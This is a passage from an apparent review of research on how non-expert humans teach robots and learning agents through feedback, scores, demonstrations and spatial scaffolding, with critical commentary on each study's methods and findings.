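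Hilpert and colleagues define a relative judgement broadly, as one that compares the robot's behaviour with what it did before or with what the teacher expects it to do later. Some of their examples fit the label loosely. They classify "avoid tiles it has already visited" as a relative judgement, but it could equally be a rule about cleaning efficiently. One investigator did most of the coding, although senior researchers reviewed it and 26 people checked the framework at a workshop. The examples show that people make relative judgements, but a precise count of them would be less meaningful.

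Many people wanted to give the robot information, such as a map of the room or the locations of the dirt and the vases. The cleaning robot learned by Q-learning, and its table of values could not store such information. People evidently assumed that the robot could understand this information, as did the person who worried about the dishwasher pods.

### Doing nothing on purpose

Some participants would have deliberately left the robot alone. One planned "to not move anything around after it started to learn the optimal path". Hilpert and colleagues count this as a signal, because a teacher may hold back to make the robot more independent or to test whether it has learned.

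Some people also said they stayed silent because they wanted the robot to explore by itself, and others because they thought it had already mastered the task ("I think the robot has it all"). A robot would receive the same silence in both cases. If a teacher who wants the robot to explore stays silent after both right and wrong actions, even an algorithm such as I-SABL can learn nothing from her silence.

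### When feedback seems to reach its limit

Other people proposed changing the robot or its surroundings instead of giving feedback. They suggested adding sensors, fitting a hand that could grip the medicine, or removing some of the vases. Hilpert and colleagues compare these roles to an engineer's and a designer's rather than a coach's.

They suggest that teachers give feedback until the robot seems to have learned all it can that way, and then switch to changing the robot or the task. A teacher who has only two buttons can't make this switch. She may keep pressing "bad" when she thinks the robot needs a better camera, and the algorithm will treat each press as evidence against the robot's last action.

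The idea is plausible, but it is an interpretation of how the mix of answers changed, and the researchers did not test it. Participants also answered the same question three times for each robot, so someone who had suggested praise after the first video might propose a sensor after the second to avoid repeating themselves. And participants could suggest a new sensor without having to buy and install it, as a real teacher would.

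### Workarounds, or part of teaching

Hilpert and colleagues object that the feedback recorded in live sessions is a "reactive mask" of workarounds for the robot's flaws. Earlier experiments offer some support. Sophie's players stopped commenting on objects because the comments had no effect, and one teacher in the maze study turned to punishment because praise seemed useless. We can infer little from either change about how these people would have taught a learner that understood them.

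The salad study can't provide evidence of such workarounds, although Hilpert and colleagues also cite it for this. Its participants responded to recorded videos, and the robot never reacted to what they said. They still switched between judging and instructing, so the switch doesn't depend on having to cope with a learner that responds badly.

Much of scaffolding consists of reacting to the learner, as when a tutor sees a hint fail and gives more help. People answering a questionnaire can't react this way because they never find out whether their hint failed. They can describe a plan, but they may change it within the first few minutes of teaching.

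Teaching a robot also changes how people see it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a simulated robot or only to supervise it. The researchers controlled the robot's behaviour in both groups, and over 15 rounds it went from many mistakes to almost perfect performance. The teachers' trust held up better after the early mistakes than the supervisors' did. The teachers also took more of the credit for the robot's improvement, even when it learned slowly.

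Chi and Malle's earlier work suggests that trust affects whether people instruct or evaluate. If so, people who only watch a robot may choose different help from people who teach it, and their answers aren't a neutral baseline for natural teaching. The videos are better evidence of the range of help people can think of than of what they would do at a particular moment. A stronger test would ask people for their plans and then have them teach, half with a responsive robot and half with an unresponsive one. If the objection is right, people with the responsive robot should keep much closer to their plans.

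### Children as teachers

Children also teach robots, usually because researchers hope the children will learn by teaching. In *Teaching social robots*, Bowman-Smith and colleagues (2025) asked 114 children aged 8 to 11 to teach a small humanoid robot called Beta where different aliens lived. The children had a chart showing, for example, which planet the blue aliens came from. They asked Beta about 20 aliens and could respond however they liked.

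Beta followed one of three scripts. With one group of children, it was always right. With another, it made "typical" mistakes, getting new material wrong and then answering correctly once it could have learned the rule. With the third, it made "atypical" mistakes, answering correctly on new material but wrongly on material it should already have known. Both error-prone versions made the same number of mistakes, but only the typical one seemed to learn.

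The researchers counted basic teaching, such as checking the chart or saying "no", separately from advanced teaching, such as giving the right answer or explaining the rule.

| Beta's behaviour | Children | Teaching acts per opportunity | Children's rating of Beta's learning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 37 | 1.31 | 3.80 |
| Typical mistakes | 39 | 1.78 | 3.92 |
| Atypical mistakes | 38 | 1.72 | 3.43 |

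Children taught about a third more when Beta made mistakes. They also noticed the pattern of the mistakes, since they rated the typical robot as having learned significantly more than the atypical one. Yet they taught these two robots about equally often, so the amount of teaching seems to have followed the number of mistakes rather than the learner's apparent progress. But the counts are averages over a whole session, so they could hide opposite trends, such as teaching that decreased for one robot and increased for the other. Bowman-Smith and colleagues note that their design can't show how an individual child's teaching shifts.

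Mistakes did not clearly change the balance between basic and advanced teaching either. This differs from the switch in the salad study, possibly because the two experiments had different rules. The adults with fixed options had to choose between judging and instructing, while a child could do both by saying "No, this one is from Colla because aliens from Colla are blue". The adults who typed freely also wrote more after errors. When people can combine judging and instructing, they may respond to an error by adding an instruction to their judgement instead of replacing the judgement.

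The children who taught the atypical robot learned the most, placing an average of 5.9 of 8 aliens correctly in a later test, compared with 4.7 and 4.4 in the other groups. Differences in how much the children taught did not explain this. The researchers suspect that the robot's odd behaviour made the children pay closer attention. A robot that helps children learn may therefore be a poor learner.

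### A robot that learned from the children

Unlike Beta, which only pretended to learn, the robots in *Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) learned from children's feedback. Several robots worked at once in ordinary classrooms, and the analysis included 53 children aged 8 and 9. In one game the robot had to choose the French word for a part of the body, and in another it had to sort French words into feminine, masculine and plural. After each answer, the child pressed "correct" or "incorrect", and a simple version of TAMER updated the robot's choices.

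The children's feedback was right 89% of the time in the vocabulary game and 74% in the grammar game. In the vocabulary game, their typical response time fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 in the last five, and the time they spent looking at a help panel fell from about one second to zero. Neither time changed significantly in the grammar game.

Tarakli interprets the faster responses as children adapting to their role as tutors, but the children may simply have learned the words or got used to the buttons. The help panel was there for the child, so using it less doesn't mean the child gave the robot less help. Because children could use the buttons only to say whether an answer was correct, they had little opportunity to use a relative standard or to switch from judging to instructing.

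The children's occasional errors could set the robot back for the rest of a game, because each game had only 15 rounds for five words, or about three rounds per word. Suppose the robot picks the right translation on its first try and the child presses "incorrect" by mistake. The robot now favors the other two translations and needs its next two rounds with that word to rule them out. By then the game is probably over. A child who could say "no, it was the first one" would correct the mistake with a single instruction.

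## Numerical scores: different standards and drifting standards

A teacher who scores from 1 to 10 can give partial credit for a near miss, which gives the learner more information than a choice between correct and incorrect. But the learner then depends on what the teacher gives credit for, which can differ between people or change while one person is teaching.

### Two ways to be nearly right

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how people give partial credit. In the study, 36 people scored a robot as it played the card game Set. Each card has four features (the number, shape, colour and fill of its symbols), each with three versions. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. Each board had 12 cards, and only one of the 220 possible three-card combinations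 was a set.

A wrong choice can be close to correct because it includes some of the cards in the solution or because it obeys the rules for some of the features. The researchers call the number of such cards c and the number of such features f. Suppose the robot picks two cards from the solution and one other card. The three cards have different numbers of symbols, which the rules allow, but for each of shape, colour and fill, two cards match and the third doesn't. Then c is 2 and f is 1. For a correct set, c is 3 and f is 4.

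On each of eight boards, participants looked for the set themselves, saw the solution, and then watched the robot try, scoring each attempt from 1 to 10. The robot followed the same script for everyone. On the first board, it got nothing right until it found the set. On the other seven, c, f or both improved from one attempt to the next, although on two of them one measure got worse as the other got better. Each person scored 34 attempts, 26 of them wrong.

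The robot did not learn during the session, and participants knew this because the experimenter had told them their scores would help it learn later. The study therefore compares people with each other, not early teaching with late teaching.

Correct sets earned 9.87 on average and wrong attempts 4.20. Everyone scored some wrong attempts higher than others, but they disagreed about which ones. To describe each person's standard, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

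score = a + β₁c + β₂f + error

Here β₁ is the credit for each card from the solution and β₂ is the credit for each feature that obeys the rules. Two invented teachers show how much the weights matter:

| The robot's choice | Teacher who scores 1 + 3c | Teacher who scores 1 + 2.25f |
|---|---|---|
| Two solution cards, no features right | 7 | 1 |
| No solution cards, three features right | 1 | 7.75 |
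| The correct set | 10 | 10 |

Both teachers are perfectly consistent and want the same result, but they disagree completely about which mistake is worse.

In the real data, both weights were statistically significant for 20 people, only the weight on c for 9, and only the weight on f for 7. On average, the regressions explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores, and participants' own explanations matched the regressions. Scores did not visibly depend on how hard people had found a board.

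The split into three groups is less certain than it looks from these figures, because the regressions appear to include the correct sets. A teacher who gave 1 to every wrong attempt and 10 to every correct set would be giving no partial credit. Yet for the 34 attempts in the script, the regression would give her weights of about 1.7 points per card and 1.0 per feature, both statistically significant, and would explain 68% of the variation in her scores. Some of the 20 people who seemed to use both measures may therefore have used only one. Fitting the regressions to the wrong attempts alone would avoid this problem.

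The regressions also leave out the order of the attempts. A choice with no solution cards and three features right was the robot's first attempt on two boards. On two others, it was the last mistake before the solution, after f had risen step by step. Georgiou and colleagues don't report a comparison of the scores for this choice across the four boards, which would show whether people judged the robot against its earlier attempts, as the dog trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study did.

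### How well the standards taught

Thirty-four scores are far too few to train a neural network to play Set, so Georgiou and colleagues used each person's regression to generate scores for new attempts. They trained one network per person, each on 10 million smaller boards of eight cards with a random choice of three. Each network received the cards and the choice, but not c or f, and learned to predict the score. The researchers then gave each network 1,000 new boards and checked whether the choice with the highest predicted score was the correct set.

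| | Average of the 36 networks | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sets after training | 62.9% | 3.2% | 100% |
| Correct sets, averaged over the whole of training | 37.3% | 1.6% | 77% |

Random guessing would find the set 1.8% of the time, so the worst network had learned almost nothing. The standard deviation after training was 41 percentage points, which suggests that many networks ended up near one extreme or the other.

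Inconsistent scoring can't explain these differences, because each simulated teacher applied one formula without error and never changed it. The simulated teachers differed only in how they gave credit. Knowledge of machine learning, AI or Set did not significantly improve a human teacher's results.

Georgiou and colleagues don't report whether the best results came from people who valued c, f or both. Learning from f may be easier, because a network can work out f from the three chosen cards, but to predict c it has to find the solution among all eight. If this is right, a teacher who rewards progress towards the rules of the game would do better than one who rewards closeness to a particular answer. A different learning algorithm might not show the same pattern.

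### The same clips, scored twice

A person's standard can also change within half an hour. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked 90 online workers to judge three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half chose "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. Everyone saw 100 clips and then, without knowing it, the same 100 again.

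The table compares how often people agreed with themselves with how often they would have done so if they had picked answers at random, with every answer equally likely:

| What counts as agreement | Real participants | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same choice of "good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% |
| Exactly the same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores no more than 1 apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores no more than 2 apart | 77.7% | 40% |

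People rarely gave exactly the same score twice, but if we ignore differences of one or two points, they were about as consistent with numbers as with two buttons. Some of the inconsistency was a general shift in their feedback rather than random variation. The overall pattern of feedback changed significantly between the two viewings for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who used the buttons.

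By the researchers' measure, 48 of the 90 people became more generous the second time, 26 became harsher and 16 stayed about the same. Most people's scores therefore drifted even though the robot was no better in the second hundred clips than in the first. A teacher who judges a learner against its own progress would have had no reason to become stricter.

### Sorting scores into praise and criticism

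Even a consistent teacher can cause problems by using only part of the scale. TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted feedback and needs negative numbers for bad actions, so Yu and colleagues subtracted 5 from each raw score. If a generous teacher gives 6 to bad actions and 9 to good ones, a bad action still counts as +1. TAMER's prediction for an action it has never tried may still be 0, in which case it repeats the bad action instead of trying another.

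Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to find the line between praise and criticism in each person's scores:

1. It sorts the first 20 scores into a positive group, for those above the average, and a negative group, for the rest.
2. It puts each new score into whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, it usually swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative one, which reduces the overlap.
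4. It replaces the score with +1 or −1, multiplied by a weight. The weight is above 1 for scores that lie beyond their own group's average, and below 1 for scores that lie between the two averages.

For the generous teacher, STEADY would treat 6 as criticism and 9 as praise.

The researchers trained a separate TAMER model on each person's feedback and ran each model ten times on the real robot. A run could earn between −50 and 14 points. On average, models trained with STEADY earned 4.2 points more than those trained with "good" and "bad", and 5.1 more than those trained with raw scores. The comparison with "good" and "bad" involves two groups of people, but the comparison with raw scores uses the same people's feedback, so differences between teachers can't explain the 5.1-point gap.

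STEADY works better for a teacher with an unusual scale than for one whose scale changes. It keeps old scores in its groups, so if the generous teacher raises her standard and starts giving 6 to good moves, STEADY will continue to treat 6 as criticism for some time. Yu and colleagues leave longer-term changes to future research.

They also tried a filter that used only recent scores. It counted a score as praise if it was above the average of the latest 20, and as criticism otherwise. Its models did worst of all, earning 6.1 points less than STEADY's. One likely reason is that such a filter counts some scores as criticism in any run of moves. If a robot makes four good moves and receives 9, 8, 9 and 8, both 8s count as criticism when compared with the run's average of 8.5.

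### Weaker reactions to a familiar robot

Some researchers want robots to learn from people's faces as well as their scores, but facial reactions change during an interaction too. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, describes two sets of recordings called REACT, which she and her colleagues first presented in 2024. Software measured how strongly people moved their facial muscles.

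In the first set, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot. In the third and fourth games, the robot's spaceship came over to help the player three times per game. In the last two games, it came only once, at the end, after it had finished its own side. People reacted significantly less to these late visits than to the earlier ones, but the robot had also changed its strategy by then. Within the third and fourth games, where the strategy stayed the same, people also reacted less to the last visit than to the first.

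In the second set, a robot photographer told 40 people jokes, asked them to smile and changed its pose before taking their picture. Reactions became slightly weaker over its 24 actions, but this trend explained little of the variation in reactions. People became more expressive within each series of four actions before a photograph.

These are reactions rather than scores, and neither robot was learning. Candon's results still matter for a robot that learns from faces, because it could mistake a familiar user's weaker smile for disapproval. If it considered only the last few seconds, it could not detect that the user now smiles less at everything.

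### A standard that rose for more than a year

Laboratory lessons are too short to show how far a standard can move. Chatbot Arena provides a much longer record. On this website, people ask a question and see answers from two anonymous language models, then vote for one answer, call a tie or rate both as bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

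For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Harder questions could have caused this, but the rise was almost as large after the researchers allowed for language, topic and difficulty. Nor was it only a matter of new people joining. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month. (The website identified voters by network address, so a few of these "voters" may have been several people.)

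Voters were becoming harder to satisfy, but their preferences between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

These voters judged the models rather than teaching them, and the models were not learning. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so the rising standard probably reflects experience with better AI in general. That is different from a teacher expecting more of one learner because that learner has improved. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether voters demanded better answers or had become quicker to spot flaws.

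They estimated each month's shift in standards from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A robot could make a similar correction by showing its teacher the same recorded attempt from time to time. If the score for that recording fell from 7 to 5, the robot could add 2 to the teacher's recent scores before comparing them with older ones.

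### Comparing only nearby attempts

Another remedy is to stop comparing early scores with late ones. Suppose the woman with the cleaning robot scores it out of 10 and wants it to finish in as few moves as possible. By the thirty-first attempt, she expects much more of it than she did at the start:

| Attempt | Moves taken | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 8 |
| 31 | 20 | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 7 |

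An algorithm that takes these scores at face value will rank a route of 40 moves above one of 20, and a route of 30 moves above all the others. Her scores put three of the six possible pairs of attempts in the wrong order, and each of those three pairs an early attempt with a late one. If the algorithm compares only attempt 1 with 2 and attempt 31 with 32, it correctly learns from both comparisons that fewer moves are better. Her higher standard lowers both late scores, so it doesn't change their order. A similar cancellation helps COACH, which needs only the gaps between scores for different actions to be right.

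*Pref-GUIDE*, the method that Ji and Chen built for drifting scores, makes such comparisons automatically. Its teachers scored the agent about twice a second for five or ten minutes. The method forms all 45 possible pairs within every run of ten consecutive scores. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. Otherwise, it records that the teacher preferred the behaviour with the higher score.

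A neural network then learns a reward, r, for each short stretch of behaviour, so that the probability of preferring A to B is

e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the network predicts that the person will prefer A 73% of the time. After the person leaves, the agent trains on these learned rewards for another 15 to 50 minutes.

The method outperformed raw scores in all three games for the 15 people with the best cognitive test results, though Ji and Chen publish this result only as learning curves. Removing either the rule for ties or the short windows made the agents perform worse.

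The method combines teachers with different standards by having the networks trained on all 50 people vote on which of two stretches of behaviour is better, then training a new network on the share of votes. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, this version beat even rewards that experts designed by hand. It draws on many people's judgements, so its success does not show that the short windows work on their own.

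Pref-GUIDE does better than Yu and colleagues' 20-score filter, probably because it doesn't treat a lower score as criticism. It records only which of two moments was better, or that they tied. But the two studies used different robots, tasks and learning algorithms, so we can't be sure that this explains the difference. The stable preferences on Chatbot Arena don't prove that Pref-GUIDE's comparisons are reliable either, because voters there saw two answers side by side, while Pref-GUIDE infers a preference from two separate scores.

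*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies a related idea to corrections instead of scores. It uses the timing of people's corrections to compare neighbouring moments of a robot's behaviour.

### Information that comparisons lose

In the cleaning example, the two nearby comparisons don't directly show that 16 moves are better than 30. The algorithm has to generalise from "fewer moves were better both times", which is easy here but may be hard for a robot that learns from camera images. Overlapping windows can help if behaviour changes gradually, because they link early attempts to late ones through the attempts between them. If the robot suddenly finds a very different route, there may be no such link.

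Comparisons also discard the size of a difference. An 8 after a 5 and a 6 after a 5 both become "the second was better". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person who compares two poor attempts can't say that both are poor.

The R4 method keeps ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" but uses only their order, so the gap between "bad" and "neutral" doesn't have to equal the gap between "neutral" and "good". It takes one attempt from each category, predicts how much reward each attempt deserves and ranks the predictions. It then adjusts the predictions to bring this ranking closer to the order of the person's ratings.

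The categories can also change during training. Early on, when most attempts are poor, R4 divides them into several categories. As better attempts appear, it groups the poor ones into a single category and adds new categories for behaviour outside the previous range. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to how people adjust their standards over time.

Changing the categories solves only part of the problem, because R4 still assumes that an attempt with a higher rating is better. The woman gave the 40-move route a 5 and the 20-move route a 4, so R4 will learn the wrong order unless it has merged those two scores into one category.

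The evidence from real people doesn't test this either. Eight people each rated 100 fixed clips in one or both of two simulated tasks, using between 4 and 12 categories. R4 learned faster and reached higher scores than an earlier ratings-based method, so it worked well despite differences between people. But the clips did not come from an agent that was learning from those people, and the changing categories were tested only with simulated teachers.

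## Scaffolding by demonstration, space and task difficulty

Scores, praise and criticism come after the robot has acted. A teacher can also help beforehand by moving the right objects within reach, showing a movement slowly or starting with an easier task. On Wood's scale, these can be strong forms of help, since preparing the learner's next step is level 4 and performing it is level 5. They also suit robots that learn from demonstrations and not from a "good" button.

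### Moving the right blocks closer

Berlin, Breazeal and Chao (2008), in *Spatial Scaffolding Cues for Interactive Robot Learning*, studied how people teach when they can't speak. They paired 72 people as teachers and learners, who sat on opposite sides of a table with 24 foam blocks in four colours and six shapes. The learner knew which figure to build, but only the teacher knew the rule the figure had to follow. In one task, the figure was a sailboat made of only red and blue blocks. In the other, it was a truck or train that used every triangle and no squares.

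Teachers helped at different times. One sorted almost all the blocks before the learner began. Another waited until the learner used a green rectangle, then pulled it out and put a red one in its place. The second teacher was responding to the learner, but the first would have given anyone the same help. Berlin and colleagues call both kinds of help "spatial scaffolding".

The most useful cue was the direction teachers moved a block. When they moved one at least 20 cm closer to the learner, it was a "good" block (one the rule favoured) 83% of the time and a forbidden one 5% of the time. Over the two tasks, a third of the blocks were good, a third forbidden and a third neutral, so random moves would have produced about 33% of each.

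The researchers gave a humanoid robot these odds, about 17 to 1. The robot kept a separate estimate for each colour and shape, and updated two of them whenever the teacher moved a block. The example below assumes that pushing a block away is equally strong evidence that it is forbidden.

| The teacher's move | Odds that red is good | Odds that triangles are good |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a red triangle closer | 17 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
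| Brings a red square closer | 289 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Pushes a green triangle away | 289 to 1 | Even |

After three moves, the robot has strong evidence that red is good and no evidence about triangles, so it concludes that the rule is about colour. It used its estimates while building, which made it more likely to pick up blocks the teacher had moved closer.

Eighteen people then taught the robot both tasks with virtual blocks on a large flat screen. Nobody told them what it was looking for, but the robot completed the figure and obeyed the rule in 33 of 36 sessions. People moved blocks for the robot much as they had for each other. Of the blocks they brought at least 20 cm closer, 79% were good and 3% were forbidden.

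This is an impressive result for untrained teachers, but the researchers did not test a version of the robot that ignored the cue. Teachers could also move the blocks themselves, so some successes may be due more to their corrections than to the robot's learning. The robot also had an easier problem than a human learner, because its designers had programmed it with the information that the rule concerned either colour or shape. Berlin and colleagues combined the moves from whole sessions, so we can't tell from their figures whether teachers moved fewer blocks once the learner had understood.

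People sometimes arrange objects for a robot even when they have no rule to teach it. In *Teaching NICO How to Grasp* (2020), people helped a humanoid robot practise picking up an object and putting it down again. When the robot gave spoken guidance, people straightened the object between attempts, and the next grasps failed less often. Some put the object back in the robot's hand after a failed grasp that the researchers had planned. This help kept the practice going, but a robot that practises only with well-placed objects may not learn to pick up badly placed ones.

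### Steps that teachers leave out

Berlin's robot needed only a few clear hints because it was choosing among a small number of possible rules. Other robots need the teacher to cover every situation, which people rarely do. Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007), in *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, found this at the University of Hertfordshire with a simple task that they had expected to cause no difficulty.

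Four people taught a tiny wheeled robot to keep its gripper arm up unless a light shone on it, and then to lower it. They moved the arm through a computer interface while the robot recorded each movement and the situation in which it happened. Later, the robot would look for the recorded situation most similar to its current one and repeat the movement that went with it. The task has four possible situations:

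| Arm | Light | What the robot should do | What all four people taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Off | Keep the arm up | Nothing |
| Up | On | Lower the arm | Lower the arm |
| Down | Off | Raise the arm | Raise the arm |
| Down | On | Keep the arm down | Nothing |

When a teacher tested the robot by shining the light, it lowered its arm correctly. It was now in a situation nobody had taught, with its arm down and the light on. The closest match it found was "arm down, light off", so it raised the arm again. That returned it to "arm up, light on", so it lowered the arm once more. It kept raising and lowering its arm for as long as the light was on.

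The result surprised all four teachers. A person who has learned to lower an arm when a light comes on doesn't need a separate lesson in keeping it there. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the teachers either thought only about actions that change something, or assumed that a robot with no instructions would do nothing.

An engineer could build the second assumption into the robot, so that it stays still in any situation nobody has taught. That would work here, but in a larger task it would also stop the robot from applying a lesson to new situations that call for the same action. The researchers also suggest that the robot point out gaps in what it has learned, much as programming software warns about an incomplete instruction, so that the teacher could fill them.

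In their second study, 12 people showed a robot how to lay a table for one. The researchers asked them to show each object and then indicate clearly where it belonged. Of the four demonstrations the researchers describe in detail, only one followed these instructions closely. That person said, for instance, "Put the knife on the right hand side of the plate". Another person began with "Put the plate here" and by the end was only naming the objects ("And then the fork...").

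The second person's help faded without any evidence that the robot was improving. The robot wasn't learning. A hidden operator made it say things like "I understand" whenever someone put an object on the table, which gave people little reason to explain more. The study shows how much people leave out when a learner seems to understand everything. People might have taught the robot better if it had looked confused.

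### How a robot's behaviour changes a demonstration

Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, tested whether people demonstrate differently when a robot seems to misunderstand. They analysed demonstrations by 58 adults with little or no experience of robots, who each showed a full-size humanoid how to do eight everyday actions. The path of the movement mattered for four of the actions, such as wiping a window with a sponge, and only the end position mattered for the other four, such as hanging up a phone.

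After each demonstration, the robot had a turn. It copied the person's path for half of the actions of each kind, and for the rest it moved the object straight to the end position. People could then repeat the demonstration as often as they liked, but the robot never changed its response to a given action. The published averages imply the following numbers of demonstrations per action:

| What matters in the action | The robot copied the path | The robot went straight to the end position |
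|---|---|---|
| The path | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| The end position | 1.6 | 2.3 |

People repeated themselves most when the robot had missed the point of the action, so they were responding to how well it did. They also repeated themselves when it hung up the phone correctly by a different route, although the researchers had expected this to satisfy them. The paper calls this second difference significant in one place and not significant in another. People seem to have thought that a good learner copies the whole movement, even when only the result matters.

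The second demonstration also differed from the first. In an earlier analysis of the first action each person taught, the researchers found that people simplified the movement if the robot had got it wrong and emphasised the important parts if it had got it partly right. This is close to what Wood recommends to tutors, but the robot never improved, so people had no reason to withdraw their help.

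The researchers also varied where the robot looked during the demonstration, with each person randomly assigned to one kind of gaze:

| The robot's gaze | Average speed of the first demonstrations | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the object or looked ahead to its end position | 0.24 m/s | 9.0 seconds |
| Moved at random between the object, the person and other relevant places | 0.28 m/s | 8.9 seconds |
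| Stayed fixed | 0.32 m/s | 6.7 seconds |

People moved significantly more slowly, and took longer, when the robot's gaze followed the object than when it was fixed. But their demonstrations did not differ significantly between the random gaze and the one that followed the object. The researchers had based the random gaze's timing on the glances of children aged one to two, so it may have looked lively enough to suggest attention. People may therefore slow down for any robot that seems to be watching, whether or not it seems to understand. Slower demonstrations could be easier to learn from, but the experiment couldn't test that because the robot wasn't learning.

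### Robots that show what they need to learn

De Greeff and Belpaeme (2015) did measure learning in *Why Robots Should Be Social*. Their robot, which had an animated face projected onto a mask, had to learn seven animal categories, such as "mammal" and "insect". In each round, the person secretly chose one of three animals on a touchscreen and pressed the name of its category. The robot guessed which animal the person meant, found out whether it was right, and adjusted what it had learned about the category. Each person played 50 rounds.

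With half of the 38 people, the robot also expressed a preference for which animal to learn about. It looked at the one least like anything it already knew and said something like "This one looks interesting". With the other half, it expressed no preference.

The robot that showed a preference guessed right in 62.6% of rounds, and the other robot in 56.6%. The difference is statistically significant and amounts to three more correct guesses in 50. The researchers had found a similar improvement in simulations, but the simulated teacher always followed the robot's preference. Real people followed it 56% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

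This suggests that the robot's preference may not have worked quite as the researchers intended. If the robot did better because it got the examples it asked for, people who followed its preferences more often should have had robots that learned better. The correlation was only 0.09, close to zero, though it is hard to measure precisely with 19 people. The benefit also appeared mainly among women, and the researchers don't know why.

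The way they measured success adds to the uncertainty. They counted the robots' correct guesses during the lesson, about animals the teacher had chosen, and did not give the robots a common test afterwards. People who saw a preference chose more fish and insects and fewer mammals. If fish are easier to recognise, the robot's score would rise even if it had learned no more.

People evidently try to fit their examples to a learner even when it doesn't ask for anything. Teachers who had no preference to follow still didn't choose at random. Mammals made up 40% of the animals in the collection but only 33% of these teachers' choices, which gave the robot a more balanced set of examples. Fourteen of the 38 said they considered what would be easy or hard for the robot.

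A robot can also show what it has learned by predicting what its teacher will do next. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this with a sorting task. Objects near the middle belonged in the closest bin, while those further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the learner moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go.

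Suppose the learner gives the "closest bin" rule a probability of 80% and the "same shape" rule 20%. The teacher picks up an object from the outer ring, and the two rules point to different bins. The learner heads for the closest bin at 80% of its top speed to show how sure it is. The teacher sees that the learner has the wrong rule for outer objects and can choose more of those objects as examples.

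Eighty-seven people taught virtual learners online, first without these predictions and then with them. Whether the predictions helped depended on what was wrong with the learner:

| The learner's starting point | Effect of the predictions on what it learned |
|---|---|
| No preference for any rule | No clear difference |
| A strong preference for the closest bin | It learned more |
| Unable to take shape into account | It learned less |

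The third learner could never have mastered the task. Its teachers gave more examples when they could see its predictions, apparently because they kept trying to correct the mistake, but they also formed a more accurate idea of what it could do.

Everyone taught without predictions first, so practice could have contributed to the gain for the second learner, although it should have helped the first learner too and didn't. The researchers then repeated the test with the second learner on a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Only 9 of 17 people understood what the robot's gaze meant, and only those nine taught it better with the gaze than without. Some of Sophie's players may have misunderstood her gaze too.

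### How long people keep teaching

A robot that learns slowly needs more help, but it may also discourage its teacher. In *RoboTeach*, Kassem, Gietl and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to teach simulated robots that differed in starting skill and learning speed. Gietl's thesis, *Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

People wore a virtual reality headset and showed a humanoid robot how to place three cubes in the right order. After each demonstration, the robot tried the task. A program simulated its learning by raising its skill 34 percentage points for each correct demonstration in the fast-learning version and 11 in the slow one. Everyone taught each version twice, once after the robot had drawn a perfect rectangle, meant to suggest high starting skill, and once after it had drawn a bad one, meant to suggest low starting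 skill.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations needed for full skill | 3 | 10 |
| Average number of demonstrations given | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Average teaching time | 104 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Average skill when the person stopped | 100% | 79% |
| Average rating of the robot's intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 2.1 |

People gave the slow robot more demonstrations, but often stopped before it had mastered the task. The fast robot usually got more than it needed, partly because the program didn't let people stop until after the fourth demonstration. The amount of teaching therefore followed the learner's needs, but not closely enough. Kassem and colleagues report that slow learners frustrated their teachers.

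They also report that people gave up sooner on robots with low starting skill. Gietl's figures offer little support for this. People gave an average of 6.5 demonstrations to robots that had drawn badly and 6.6 to those that had drawn well, and teaching time didn't differ significantly either.

Every demonstration consisted of placing the same three cubes, so people could change how much they taught but had little room to change how they taught. Gietl found that their motivation and confidence depended on whether the robot eventually succeeded, regardless of how fast it learned. He also summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers decided in advance whether a robot would succeed or fail. When it failed, people trusted both the robot and themselves less, and found the teaching more demanding.

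### When a robot learns and when it seems to learn

Many of the robots in these experiments weren't learning, and people adapted to them anyway. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, explain this by separating how often a robot updates what it knows from how often its teacher thinks it does. Their scale has four levels of "coupling" between teaching and learning:

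| Coupling | When the robot updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | A warehouse robot ignores corrections while researchers measure its normal performance |
| Singular | Once, after the whole lesson | A robot collects all its demonstrations and trains on them later |
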